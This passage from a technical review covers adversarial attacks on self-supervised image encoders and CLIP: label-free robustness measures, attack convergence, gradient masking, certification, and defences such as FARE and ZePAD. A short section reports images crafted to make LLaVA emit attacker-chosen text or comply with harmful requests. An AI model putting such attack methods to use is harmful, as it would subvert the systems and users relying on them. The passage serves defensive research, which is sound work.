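| C | 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 17% | A and B |
| D | 10 | 14 | 4 | 50% | none |

The universal quantile is the share of pairs of clean images that are no farther apart than the attacked representation is from its original:

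universal quantile = P[d(f(x′), f(x″)) ≤ d(f(x̂), f(x))]

Here x̂ is the attacked version of x, and x′ and x″ are random images from the collection. Image A moved by 5, and three of the six pairs are at most 5 apart, so image A's quantile is 50%.

Breakaway risk is the probability that the attacked representation is closer to a random other image than to its own clean version:

breakaway risk = P[d(f(x̂), f(x′)) < d(f(x̂), f(x))]

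Each of the four attacked images is compared with the three other images. In 3 of these 12 comparisons, the other image is closer than the clean version, so the risk is 25%. Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of attacked images for which no other image is closer than the clean version. This is true of A and D, so the accuracy is 50%. A and D also moved the farthest, so an attacked image can move far and still be closest to its clean version.

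The remaining measures use targeted attacks. Let a be the image x attacked towards x′, and let a′ be x′ attacked towards x. The relative quantile is the share of the original distance that the attack leaves:

relative quantile = d(f(a), f(x′)) / d(f(x), f(x′))

Despite its name, the relative quantile is a ratio, and it exceeds 1 if the attack ends farther from the target than it started. Suppose A is at 0 and C is at 4. If the attack on A towards C reaches 2.6, it ends 1.4 from C, so the relative quantile is 1.4/4 = 35%. If the attack on C towards A reaches 1.8, it ends 1.8 from A, so the relative quantile is 1.8/4 = 45%.

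The two attacks have passed each other, and A's clean representation is now closer to the altered C than to the altered A. Overlap risk is the probability of this happening for a random pair, and the adversarial margin measures by how much:

overlap risk = P[d(f(x), f(a′)) < d(f(x), f(a))]

adversarial margin = [d(f(x), f(a′)) − d(f(x), f(a))] / d(f(x), f(x′))

For A and C, the margin is (1.8 − 2.6)/4 = −20%. A negative margin means overlap. If the attack on D towards A reaches only 7, the margin for A and D is (7 − 2.6)/10 = 44%, so this pair doesn't overlap.

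If representations are one-dimensional and the encoder is continuous, overlap means that the attacker can give the two images the same representation. In higher dimensions, overlap doesn't guarantee this, because a and a′ may lie in different directions from x. The overlap risk therefore indicates possible collisions but doesn't count actual ones.

Multiplying every representation by 10 changes none of the six measures, so the overall scale of an encoder's representations doesn't affect its scores. Rescaling a single coordinate does change the measures, even if the probe's weights compensate, so two encoders that are equally useful and equally easy to fool could still get different scores.

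The results also depend on the choice of images. In a collection of only cat photographs, the clean distances would probably be smaller and the universal quantiles higher. Near-duplicates are also a problem, because confusing two almost identical photographs may do no harm. Petrov and Kwiatkowska reply that such pairs are rare in a diverse collection, and that an image should in any case be closest to a visually indistinguishable copy of itself. The first argument works well for breakaway risk, which averages over random pairs, but less well for nearest-neighbour accuracy, where a single near-duplicate can cause a failure.

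### Far from home but even farther from other images

MOCOv2's scores appear contradictory. Its median universal quantile was 99.9% after 50 untargeted steps. In a 25-step run, its nearest-neighbour accuracy was 0%, but its breakaway risk was only 0.254%. The difference in step count hardly matters, since the quantile had already reached 99.0% after ten steps.

The universal quantile measures only the length of the movement. Breakaway risk depends on its direction as well. Let p be the movement of the representation, and let s be the shift from x to another image x′. With Euclidean distance, the attacked representation is closer to x′ than to x if

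‖p − s‖² < ‖p‖², or equivalently p · s > ½‖s‖²

The movement must therefore cover more than half the distance to x′, measured along the line from x to x′. Movement perpendicular to that line covers none of this distance, however long it is. MOCOv2 outputs 2,048 numbers, so there are many directions in which a representation can move away from x without approaching most other images. The attacked representation can then be far from its clean version and even farther from the representations of nearly all other images.

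Nearest-neighbour accuracy is much stricter, because one closer image is enough for a failure. The test used PASS, a collection of about 1.4 million photographs without people, and 0.254% of those is more than 3,500 images. Accuracy also depends strongly on the size of the collection. If each other image independently had a 0.254% chance of being closer, the clean version would still be the nearest 78% of the time among 100 other images, but almost never among 10,000. Breakaway risk would be the same in both cases.

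The number that matters depends on the system built on the encoder. An image search that returns the closest match fails if a wrong image is closer than the right one. A classifier may fail without a breakaway if the attack moves the representation across a decision boundary. It may also keep its prediction despite a breakaway if the closer images belong to the same class.

### Nine standard encoders on PASS

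Petrov and Kwiatkowska estimated the distribution of clean distances from all pairs among 10,000 PASS images, about 50 million pairs. They attacked 1,000 images for the untargeted measures and 1,000 pairs for overlap. The table gives their results for encoders without adversarial training, with Euclidean distance and ε = 0.05. The quantiles and margins are medians:

| Encoder | Universal quantile, 5 steps | Relative quantile, 50 steps | Breakaway risk | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Overlap risk | Adversarial margin |
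|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.7% | 27.4% | 0.120% | 0.0% | 92.5% | −18.6% |
| PixPro | 14.4% | 37.6% | 0.190% | 0.0% | 39.7% | 4.1% |
| AMDIM | 81.3% | 44.3% | 0.414% | 0.1% | 34.3% | 2.7% |
| SimCLRv2 | 43.7% | 36.4% | 0.039% | 0.1% | 45.6% | 1.2% |
| SimSiam | 72.6% | 28.1% | 0.146% | 0.0% | 40.7% | 1.6% |
| MOCO with non-semantic negatives | 46.8% | 22.2% | 0.211% | 0.0% | 93.5% | −27.2% |
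| MOCOv2 | 65.1% | 20.5% | 0.254% | 0.0% | 91.8% | −16.5% |
| MAE | 3.2% | 33.7% | 0.238% | 0.0% | 19.8% | 11.1% |
| MOCOv3 | 91.1% | 20.3% | 0.230% | 0.0% | 62.8% | −3.4% |

A robust encoder would have a high relative quantile, nearest-neighbour accuracy and margin, and low values in the other columns. No encoder is best in all of them. AMDIM is the hardest to move towards a chosen target, but it has the highest breakaway risk, more than ten times that of SimCLRv2. MAE has the lowest overlap risk, but its breakaway risk is about six times that of SimCLRv2. An encoder can be hard to move towards a particular image and still be easy to push in some other direction.

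Some columns also separate the encoders better than others. Nearest-neighbour accuracy is useless for ranking them because 0.1% is a single image out of 1,000. The universal quantile separates them after five steps, but after 50 steps it is 99.9% for all nine encoders, the highest value in the results.

The published commentary sometimes contradicts these numbers. It describes AMDIM as worst on nearest-neighbour accuracy, though AMDIM ties for best, and MAE as having the lowest breakaway risk, though SimCLRv2's is lower. The results also include "average certified radius", on which AMDIM scores highest, but this measure isn't label-free because it comes from a linear probe trained with labels.

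Petrov and Kwiatkowska conclude that the training objective, not the architecture, determines robustness. They base this partly on MAE and MOCOv3, which are both transformers but score very differently. However, they tested a large MAE and a small MOCOv3, so size could explain some of the difference.

It is also unclear how well the measures predict damage to a downstream system. If they predicted it well, the relative quantile would have a clearly negative correlation with the impersonation rate. Over these nine encoders, the rank correlation between the relative quantile and the cat-and-dog impersonation rate after 50 steps is about +0.27. Nine encoders are too few for a firm conclusion, and the two tests used different images, but the result does not support using the relative quantile as a substitute for testing a head. The evidence is more favourable for ordinary image edits such as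 JPEG compression and changes in brightness. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured how such edits move the representations of six large encoders and found that their robustness scores can predict the loss of downstream performance.

### Too few steps for the budget

All these scores depend on how close U-PGD came to the best possible attack. The step size was α = 0.001, about a quarter of one pixel level, so 50 steps can move an input value by at most 0.05 from its random start. Crossing the full width of the ball takes 100 steps for ε = 0.05 and 200 for ε = 0.10.

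A simple calculation shows how much of the budget the attack could use. Suppose the gradient for an input value always has the same sign, so that the best choice is to move it to one edge of the ball. After K steps from a uniformly random start, the value has on average moved this far from the clean value in the right direction:

s − s²/(4ε), where s = Kα and s is at most 2ε

| Measurement | ε | Steps | Average useful shift | Share of budget |
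|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles, shortest run | 0.05 | 5 | 0.0049 | 10% |
| Overlap risk and adversarial margin | 0.05 | 10 | 0.0095 | 19% |
| Breakaway risk and nearest-neighbour accuracy | 0.05 | 25 | 0.0219 | 44% |
| Quantiles, longest run | 0.05 | 50 | 0.0375 | 75% |
| Quantiles, longest run | 0.10 | 50 | 0.0438 | 44% |

The published results confirm that the search hadn't converged. The best attack at ε = 0.10 must be at least as strong as the best at ε = 0.05. Yet for all seven encoders in the main comparison, the 50-step targeted attack left a larger share of the distance uncovered at ε = 0.10. The share rose from 44.3% to 47.3% for AMDIM and from 20.5% to 21.9% for MOCOv2. The attack is probably weaker because doubling the budget doubles the size of the random start but raises the useful shift by only a sixth.

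More steps were also still helping at the smaller budget, where SimSiam's relative quantile fell from 44.1% at 30 steps to 28.1% at 50. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends plotting success against the number of steps until the curve levels off, then doubling the steps to check that nothing changes. For a budget of eight levels, it suggests that white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of one level each. The 50-step attack, with steps of a quarter of a level, falls well short of that.

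The finding that standard encoders are vulnerable holds despite the weak search, because the attack succeeds with only a fraction of its budget. A stronger search could hardly raise a universal quantile of 99.9%. It is also still valid to compare how quickly different encoders fail under the same short attack.

The scores are less reliable as estimates of the worst case. The true universal quantiles can only be higher, and the true relative quantiles can only be lower. Stronger targeted attacks would probably also raise the overlap risks, and the order of the encoders could change. Low scores are the most doubtful, including the 0% overlap risks for adversarially trained versions of MOCOv2, which were measured with only ten attack steps.

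### Gradient masking

Even a long attack can fail if the gradient is misleading. In gradient masking, adversarial inputs exist, but the model lacks useful gradients for finding them. For example, an encoder that first rounds every pixel to one of eight levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, since a tiny change usually leaves the rounded image the same. U-PGD would then stay near its starting point, even though a perturbation that moved many pixels across a rounding threshold could greatly change the representation.

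Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for classifiers and found that seven relied on such effects. They broke six of these completely and one partly. Some of the defences used operations without a usable gradient, as in the rounding example. An attacker can get around this by keeping the rounding when computing the output and ignoring it when computing the gradient. Other defences added randomness, which the attacker can average out over many samples, or used very long computations in which the gradient vanished or exploded.

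Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs. They apply to encoders too if the tester measures divergence instead of misclassification:

| What should hold for a working attack | How to check it on an encoder |
|---|---|
| Many steps beat one step | U-PGD moves the representation at least as far as U-FGSM |
| A larger budget helps | The universal quantile rises with ε, and the relative quantile falls |
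| Gradients beat random search | None of 100,000 random perturbations does better than U-PGD |
| Gradients beat attacks without them | A search that uses only the encoder's outputs does no better |
| An unlimited budget always succeeds | At ε = 1, a targeted attack reaches a relative quantile of 0 |

The last check works because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a budget of ε = 1 lets the attacker turn the source into the target. Even at ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey square, and no encoder can distinguish the results. If an encoder still looks robust at this budget, the attack is faulty.

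*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* adds a transfer check, in which the tester computes perturbations on a similar model without the defence and applies them to the defended model. If these work better than perturbations computed directly on the defended model, the defended model's gradients are probably misleading.

The targeted runs on PASS fail the budget check, but the short steps are enough to explain this without gradient masking. A failed check shows that something is wrong with the attack but doesn't identify the cause, and passing every check doesn't prove that nothing is wrong. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* against treating the five signs as a conclusive test, especially for defences that inject random noise. Petrov and Kwiatkowska leave gradient-free attacks to future work and use a certificate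 as a second line of evidence.

### Center smoothing

A certificate provides what an attack can't, an upper limit on the movement. The limit holds against every attack within a budget, including ones that nobody has invented. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, obtain such a limit by replacing the encoder with a smoothed version:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, and encode each noisy copy.
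2. Look for the smallest ball that contains at least half of these representations, and output its centre. In practice, take the representation with the smallest median distance to the others.
3. Encode a fresh set of noisy copies, and measure how far each lands from this centre.
4. Find the distance R within which a share q of them falls.

The smoothed representation then moves by at most 3R for any perturbation whose Euclidean length is at most ε₁. The share q is slightly larger than

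p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(½ + Δ) + ε₁/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Δ is a small allowance for sampling error. With σ = ε₁ = 0.25 and Δ = 0.05, p is about 87%.

The guarantee holds because a small shift of the image changes the distribution of its noisy copies only slightly. If 87% of the clean image's copies land within R of the clean centre, at least 55% of any attacked image's copies land there too. The ball that defines the attacked image's own centre also contains about half of the attacked image's copies. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the two balls overlap. By the triangle inequality, their centres would be at most 2R apart if computed exactly, and the approximation in step 2 raises this limit to 3R.

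This proof uses the triangle inequality, which U-PGD itself doesn't need. Squared Euclidean distance satisfies only a weaker version of the inequality, so the limit grows to 10R. The proof still holds if the distance between two different representations can be zero.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska used 10,000 noisy copies for each centre and 100,000 for each radius, with σ = 0.25. To compare encoders, they converted the certified distances into universal quantiles. The certificate holds with 99% probability. The remaining 1% is the chance that unlucky noise samples produce an invalid certificate, not the proportion of attacks that succeed.

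The certificate applies only to the smoothed encoder, so the original encoder f has no guarantee. Using the smoothed encoder requires encoding thousands of noisy copies of every image. Kumar and Goldstein needed one to three minutes to certify each example in their experiments, which used other kinds of networks.

It also covers far smaller perturbations than those used in the attacks on PASS. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 0.05 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 19.4. With σ = 0.25, 100,000 samples and Δ = 0.05, the method can't certify lengths above about 0.6, because q would have to exceed 100%. A good certificate is therefore evidence that the smoothed encoder changes slowly around an image, but it can't rule out a successful U-PGD attack with ε = 0.05.

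### Verifying contrastive encoders

Wang and Liu (2022), in *Robustness Verification for Contrastive Learning*, certify the encoder itself, under the same ℓ∞ limit that U-PGD uses. They take an image x and another image x′, called the negative, and ask whether every perturbed version x̂ within the budget is still more similar to x than to x′. With cosine similarity, the condition is

(f(x)/‖f(x)‖ − f(x′)/‖f(x′)‖) · f(x̂) > 0

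The term in brackets is fixed, so the left-hand side is the output of the encoder with one extra linear layer. Verification programs written for classifiers can then compute a lower bound on this output over the whole ball. If the bound is positive, no perturbation within the budget can make the image look more like the negative. A binary search over ε finds the largest budget that can be certified this way, called the certified radius.

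The question resembles the one behind breakaway risk, but breakaway risk considers only the perturbation that moves x̂ farthest from x. Wang and Liu consider the worst perturbation for each particular negative. The three approaches compare as follows:

| | U-PGD | Center smoothing | Wang and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | A movement that is possible | A limit on all movements | A budget within which x stays closer than x′ |
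| Applies to | The encoder | A smoothed version | The encoder |
| Limit on the perturbation | ℓ∞ | Euclidean length | ℓ∞ |
| Certainty of the guarantee | No guarantee | 99% | Complete |
| Encoders tested | ResNet-50 and vision transformers | ResNet-50 and vision transformers | Networks with three to five layers |

Exact verification is NP-complete, so the programs replace each non-linear unit with looser linear bounds and may fail to prove a true claim. Wang and Liu tested two programs on small networks: CROWN, which is fast, and a slower one based on β-CROWN. For CIFAR-10 images with five negatives each, CROWN took an average of 3.7 seconds and the slower program about 15 minutes.

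The two programs can differ greatly in how many pairs they prove safe for the same encoder. For one adversarially trained encoder of handwritten digits, PGD at ε = 0.3 failed on all 100 test pairs. CROWN proved only 3 of them safe, while the slower program proved 85. The other 15 are undecided because neither the attack nor the proof succeeded.

As Wang and Liu trained encoders against stronger attacks, the average certified radius increased along with a supervised measure of robustness, the accuracy of a linear classifier under attack. The radius also varies between images. For one CIFAR-10 encoder, about 90% of 500 images had average radii between 0.044 and 0.093, and a blurred picture of a deer had a much smaller average radius than a clear picture of a dog.

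They also present a theorem that the encoder's robust radius, the largest budget for which the similarity condition holds, is at least as large as the robust radius of a downstream classifier. Even if this is true, a large encoder radius doesn't guarantee that the classifier is robust, because the classifier's radius can be much smaller.

The theorem also doesn't hold for every head, because its proof uses a statistical model of which representations count as similar to x instead of the head's actual boundary. One counterexample uses an encoder that returns its two inputs unchanged, with x = (1, 0) and the negative x′ = (0, 1). The similarity condition fails once ε reaches 0.5, where both images can become (0.5, 0.5). A linear head with the score 4x₁ − x₂ puts the two images in different classes, and its decision for x survives every perturbation below 0.8. This exceeds the encoder's radius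 of 0.5, the theorem's limit, because the head's boundary lies much closer to x′ than to x. *RVCL* (Wang and Liu, 2023), a longer version of the work, adds a probabilistic form of verification to the deterministic one.

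## Training encoders to resist label-free attacks

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training procedure. In each training step, the developer attacks the current encoder and then adjusts its weights so that the same attack would do less damage. With θ for the encoder's weights, the problem is

minimise over θ: the average over images x of [ max ℒ(θ, x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

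The inner maximisation changes the image with the weights fixed, and the outer minimisation changes the weights with the attacked image fixed. Developers can't solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so they approximate it with a few steps of PGD. Any label-free attack can serve as the inner step.

### Why the encoder doesn't learn a constant

In the simplest label-free version, the attack would raise the divergence d(f(x + δ), f(x)) and the weight update would lower it. But an encoder that gives every image the same vector has zero divergence under every perturbation. Such an encoder is robust but useless, so the outer loss must include a term that a constant encoder cannot minimize.

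Petrov and Kwiatkowska use a contrastive loss for the outer step. The attacked image has to match a clean view of the same image better than it matches K other images, called negatives. A constant encoder gives the clean view and all the negatives the same similarity to the attacked image, so its loss stays at ln(K + 1), the value for random guessing. With 999 negatives, this is about 6.9.

Methods without negatives need a different safeguard. Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime*, adapted BYOL, which trains an "online" network to predict the output of a "target" network. The target network's weights ξ are a slow-moving average of the online weights:

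ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ, where τ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1

Gowal and colleagues' method, BYORL, takes two views of an image and passes the second through the target network. PGD then perturbs the first view to minimize the cosine similarity between the online network's output and the target network's output. The outer step updates the online weights to raise that similarity. Because the target network changes slowly, the online network can't pull both outputs to a common constant in a few steps. This discourages collapse but doesn't rule it out. The risk of collapse increased when they also trained the online network to give the clean and attacked views similar outputs.

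With labels for only 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, a classifier on the resulting encoder was 75.5% accurate under attacks of Euclidean length up to 128/255. The best earlier result, which used all the labels, was 72.9%. Gowal and colleagues also found that a linear classifier on top of the encoder could be robust without adversarial training of its own.

### Ten epochs of fine-tuning on MOCOv2

Petrov and Kwiatkowska took a MOCOv2 encoder trained for 200 epochs and trained it for ten more with attacked images. They made two random views of each image and attacked the first. They computed MOCOv2's contrastive loss for both the clean and attacked versions of the first view, using the second view as the positive example each time.

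They trained three versions, which differ only in the inner attack. One used targeted U-PGD, which pulled each image towards the representation of another image in the batch. Another used untargeted U-PGD, and the last used a batch attack on the contrastive loss itself. The label-free measures below are for ε = 0.05:

| Measure | Original | Targeted | Untargeted | Loss-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
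| Linear-probe accuracy on clean images | 67.4% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 57.2% |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy under attack | 0.0% | 17.0% | 35.6% | 64.4% |
| Universal quantile, 30 steps | 99.9% | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Universal quantile, 50 steps | 99.9% | 75.4% | 30.4% | 3.4% |
| Relative quantile, 50 steps | 20.5% | 62.8% | 64.8% | 71.6% |
| Impersonation, 3 steps | 34.2% | 18.9% | 15.7% | 15.2% |
| Impersonation, 10 steps | 62.8% | 60.1% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
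| Impersonation, 50 steps | 76.4% | 76.2% | 71.8% | 71.9% |

All three versions improved on every label-free measure. The loss-based version improved most but lost the most accuracy. Petrov and Kwiatkowska think a better balance between the losses on clean and attacked images could reduce this drop in accuracy. They also suggest separate batch normalisation for clean and attacked images, so that each kind has its own settings for rescaling the network's internal values.

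Part of the improvement may come from slowing the attack rather than preventing it. For the version trained on targeted attacks, the universal quantile rose from 9.8% after 30 steps to 75.4% after 50. Fifty of these short steps can move an input value only halfway across the ball, so a longer attack would probably push the representation farther. The nearest-neighbour accuracies come from 25-step attacks, so they are probably too high.

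The delay is clearer for impersonation attacks. Training roughly halved their success rate at three steps, but at 50 steps the best version lowered it by less than five percentage points. Petrov and Kwiatkowska argue that successful attacks on the retrained encoders distort the image in more meaningful ways, sometimes adding features that resemble the target animal, so a person could notice them, though this helps only if someone looks at the images. They also expect that adversarial training over all 200 epochs would lower the rate further, but they didn't test this.

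The retrained encoders appear to rely less on fine texture. When Petrov and Kwiatkowska removed high-frequency components from the images, the probe on the original encoder lost about five points of accuracy, while the probes on the retrained encoders lost about two.

### MOCOv3 became easier to impersonate

The same three attacks gave a very different result on the transformer-based MOCOv3:

| Measure | Original | Targeted | Untargeted | Loss-based |
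|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-probe accuracy on clean images | 68.6% | 67.9% | 66.5% | 65.3% |
| Overlap risk | 62.8% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 4.4% |
| Relative quantile, 50 steps | 20.3% | 31.3% | 30.6% | 26.2% |
| Breakaway risk | 0.230% | 0.406% | 0.401% | 0.285% |
| Impersonation, 3 steps | 21.0% | 38.3% | 29.7% | 22.7% |
| Impersonation, 50 steps | 90.2% | 95.6% | 95.4% | 95.4% |

Some label-free measures improved considerably, and attacks ended farther from their targets as measured by the relative quantile. But more cats were mistaken for dogs, and more dogs for cats, than before the training. A developer who checked only overlap risk and the relative quantile would have released an encoder that was more vulnerable to the attack it was trained to resist.

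Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggest that the learning rate was too low, although they had raised it tenfold for the fine-tuning. They also take the small loss of clean accuracy as a sign that the training was less aggressive than for MOCOv2. They leave open whether transformers are fundamentally harder to train this way.

Gentle training could explain a small improvement, but not why impersonation became easier than with no adversarial training. The linear probes may have contributed, because each version had its own probe and so the decision boundaries changed along with the representations. If the new boundaries lay closer to the cats and dogs, an attack could succeed from farther away.

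### FARE keeps the original representations

Fine-tuning also changes the representations of clean images. Anyone who has built a head on the old encoder may then have to retrain it. Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) to avoid this for CLIP. They keep a frozen copy f₀ of the original image encoder and train a new encoder f, which starts with the same weights, to minimise

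L(x) = max ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖₂² over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner attack uses PGD to perturb an image so that the new encoder's output moves away from the original encoder f₀'s representation of the clean image. The outer update then trains the new encoder to reduce that distance. An encoder that gave every image the same output would do badly on this objective because f₀ gives different images different representations.

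Before the first update, f and f₀ are identical, so the inner attack is untargeted U-PGD with squared Euclidean distance, and its gradient at the clean image is zero. Once the encoders differ, this gradient is usually nonzero.

If L(x) = ρ², the new clean representation lies within ρ of the old one, because δ = 0 is an allowed perturbation. By the triangle inequality, no perturbation within the budget can therefore move the new representation by more than 2ρ. However, PGD may miss the true maximum, and a low loss on training images doesn't guarantee a low loss on new ones.

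Schlarmann and colleagues proved their bound on CLIP's similarities for this purpose: if fine-tuning changes the representation little, comparisons between images and text stay nearly the same. For any text vector t,

|cos(f(x), t) − cos(f₀(x), t)| ≤ 2 ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖₂ / max(‖f(x)‖₂, ‖f₀(x)‖₂)

The proof scales all the vectors to length 1. The similarities then differ by at most the distance between the two scaled image vectors, and the reverse triangle inequality bounds that distance by the right-hand side.

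### FARE against supervised fine-tuning

The comparison method, TeCoA (Mao et al., 2023), trains CLIP on attacked ImageNet images with their labels. Its loss is cross-entropy over the cosine similarities between an image and the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Schlarmann and colleagues argue that this can distort the representation for any class outside that list. Training on cosine similarity also doesn't constrain the length of the representation, and changes in length can harm vision-language models.

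They trained both methods on ImageNet for two epochs with ten PGD steps per image, and FARE ignored the labels. This took about 0.2% of the computation for CLIP's original training. They made one version with a budget of two levels out of 255 and another with four. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, average accuracy on 13 other datasets, and an average score for the vision-language model LLaVA on two captioning and two question-answering tasks. All the attacks in the table have a budget of four levels:

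| Encoder | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: attacked | Other datasets: clean | Other datasets: attacked | LLaVA: clean | LLaVA: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, 2 levels | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 27.0% | 61.6 | 19.0 |
| FARE, 2 levels | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 20.5% | 71.1 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, 4 levels | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% | 55.2 | 24.0 |
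| FARE, 4 levels | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% | 65.0 | 26.3 |

TeCoA did better on ImageNet, whose labels it had used. On the other datasets, FARE's main advantage was its clean accuracy, about seven points higher at either training budget. The four-level versions were almost equally robust on those datasets, but the two-level FARE encoder was 6.5 points worse under attack than its TeCoA counterpart. In LLaVA, FARE did better on both clean and attacked images, even though nobody had retrained the language model or the layers connecting it to the encoder.

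Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output a sentence the attacker chose, such as advice to sell stocks. At an attack budget of four levels, all 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder, three with the FARE encoder trained at two levels, and none with either encoder trained at four levels.

Another test used images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. At a budget of 16 levels, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 requests when it used the original encoder and 15 when it used FARE. The model with FARE complied with 13 even without an attack, so the attack added little. Schlarmann and colleagues caution that this test may overestimate robustness because such attacks are still improving.

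### Successors to FARE

Training with a larger budget worsens the conflict between robustness and clean performance. *LORE* (2025) reports that clean accuracy then falls sharply and training can become unstable early on. FARE handles the conflict with a single loss, while LORE adds an explicit constraint on how far the clean representations may drift, enforced by Lagrangian optimisation. In its experiments, LORE achieved better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than FARE, and training remained stable at larger budgets.

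Other work brings text back into training. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) guides the attack and the fine-tuning with higher-quality text instead of the short class-name templates used by supervised methods like TeCoA. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds on both TeCoA and FARE. Its method, CARE, starts several networks from the same CLIP encoder. Two of them are experts that each generate their own PGD attack from the same clean image, and an additional loss aligns the networks' representations.

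FARE protects only the image encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP also needs a robust text encoder and introduces LEAF, a method for training one to resist attacks on the text input.

A defender can also modify the image at test time. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) uses CLIP's own encoder to compute a counter-perturbation, then adds it to the image. This made FARE encoders more robust. The gain was larger than for two encoders with supervised adversarial fine-tuning, but smaller than for the original CLIP. According to the paper, adversarial fine-tuning reduces the gain because it makes encoders less sensitive to small pixel changes, and the counter-perturbation depends on that sensitivity.

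### Combining several encoders

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* aims to preserve accuracy on clean images by using three encoders at once. The defender adversarially fine-tunes two public encoders pre-trained with different self-supervised methods, then trains a third on clean local images only. The adversarial fine-tuning uses labels, unlike FARE, and combines a classification loss with a loss that keeps the distances between attacked images similar to those between the clean originals.

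Each encoder has its own classification head, and the defence, ZePAD, averages their predictions. If m is the highest class probability from one head, that head's weight is proportional to

m · exp(3(m − 0.5))

A head that is 90% confident therefore gets about six times the weight of one that is 50% confident. The idea is that the clean encoder will be more confident on clean images and the adversarially trained encoders on attacked images.

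In one comparison of defences for a SimCLR encoder, tested on STL-10, ZePAD scored 82.1% on clean images and 72.1% to 77.6% under five attacks. The best earlier defence, Gen-AF, scored 68.7% on clean images and 62.3% to 68.7% under attack.

The "zero sacrifice" in the title isn't always accurate. With an encoder trained by SupCon on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.2% to 92.4%. The largest gains came on tasks unlike the public encoder's training data. On house numbers, for example, average clean accuracy rose from 65.2% to 94.4% for encoders trained on ImageNet. Much of that gain probably comes from the third encoder, which was trained on the task's own images. The undefended system had no such encoder.

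ZePAD can also flag an image as attacked if the adversarially trained encoders are more confident than the clean one by at least 0.1. Against AdvEncoder, this test was right 82.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 63.9% of the time on images of house numbers.

### Detecting attacks with CLIP

Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, use CLIP's sensitivity to small perturbations as a detector. Their method, A⁴D, compares an image with ten captions, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". The detector needs about 200 clean images for calibration:

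1. Compute the ten similarities for every clean image, and scale each to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Find the first principal component, the direction in which the ten scaled similarities vary most.
3. For a new image, compute and scale the similarities in the same way, then project them onto that direction. A high score suggests an attack.

They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. Across four classifiers, the AUC was 94% to 100% for FGSM, 95% to 100% for PGD and 83% to 99% for iterated FGSM. It was much lower for DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (both 63% to 86%), which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. Krakover and colleagues found that these two attacks tend to alter existing edges in the image, while the others add something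 closer to noise.

The detector requires no information about the classifier, but examples of attacks helped Krakover and colleagues design it. They chose the captions by hand, based on how well each worked on a validation set. The wording matters a great deal, since "An image with noise" separated clean from attacked images well and "A noisy image" did not.

### Whether the attacker knew the defence

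A defence can look strong simply because the attacker computed the perturbation for a different system. The evaluations differ greatly in this respect:

| Defence | Attacks in the tests | What the attacker computed gradients through |
|---|---|---|
| BYORL | AutoPGD with two losses, MultiTargeted, Square | The trained encoder and its classifier (Square uses no gradients) |
| Fine-tuned MOCOv2 and MOCOv3 | Untargeted and targeted U-PGD, up to 50 steps | The fine-tuned encoder |
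| FARE | AutoPGD, with up to 10,000 steps for chosen sentences | The fine-tuned encoder and the classifier or language model |
| ZePAD | AdvEncoder, PAP, UAP, UAPGD, SSP | Public encoders, without the full defence |
| A⁴D | FGSM, PGD, iterated FGSM, AutoAttack, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, Square | A separate classifier (Square uses no gradients) |

BYORL, the MOCO fine-tuning and FARE change only the encoder's weights, so an attacker who has the new weights knows the whole defence. The tests of BYORL and FARE used strong searches, and the BYORL tests included a gradient-free attack to check for gradient masking. Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested their fine-tuned MOCOv2 with a weaker search but also computed robustness certificates. At a Euclidean radius of 0.935, a smoothed classifier on the fine-tuned encoder had about three times the certified accuracy of one on the original. Gradient masking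 can't explain that difference, but the result applies to smoothed classifiers and much smaller perturbations.

ZePAD's "white-box" attacker knows which two public encoders the defender started from and what data they trained on. It doesn't optimise against the fine-tuned encoders, the local encoder and the weighted average together. On four of the six datasets, ZePAD's average accuracy was higher against this attacker than against the attacker with less knowledge. The encoder combinations differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the attack made little use of the extra knowledge.

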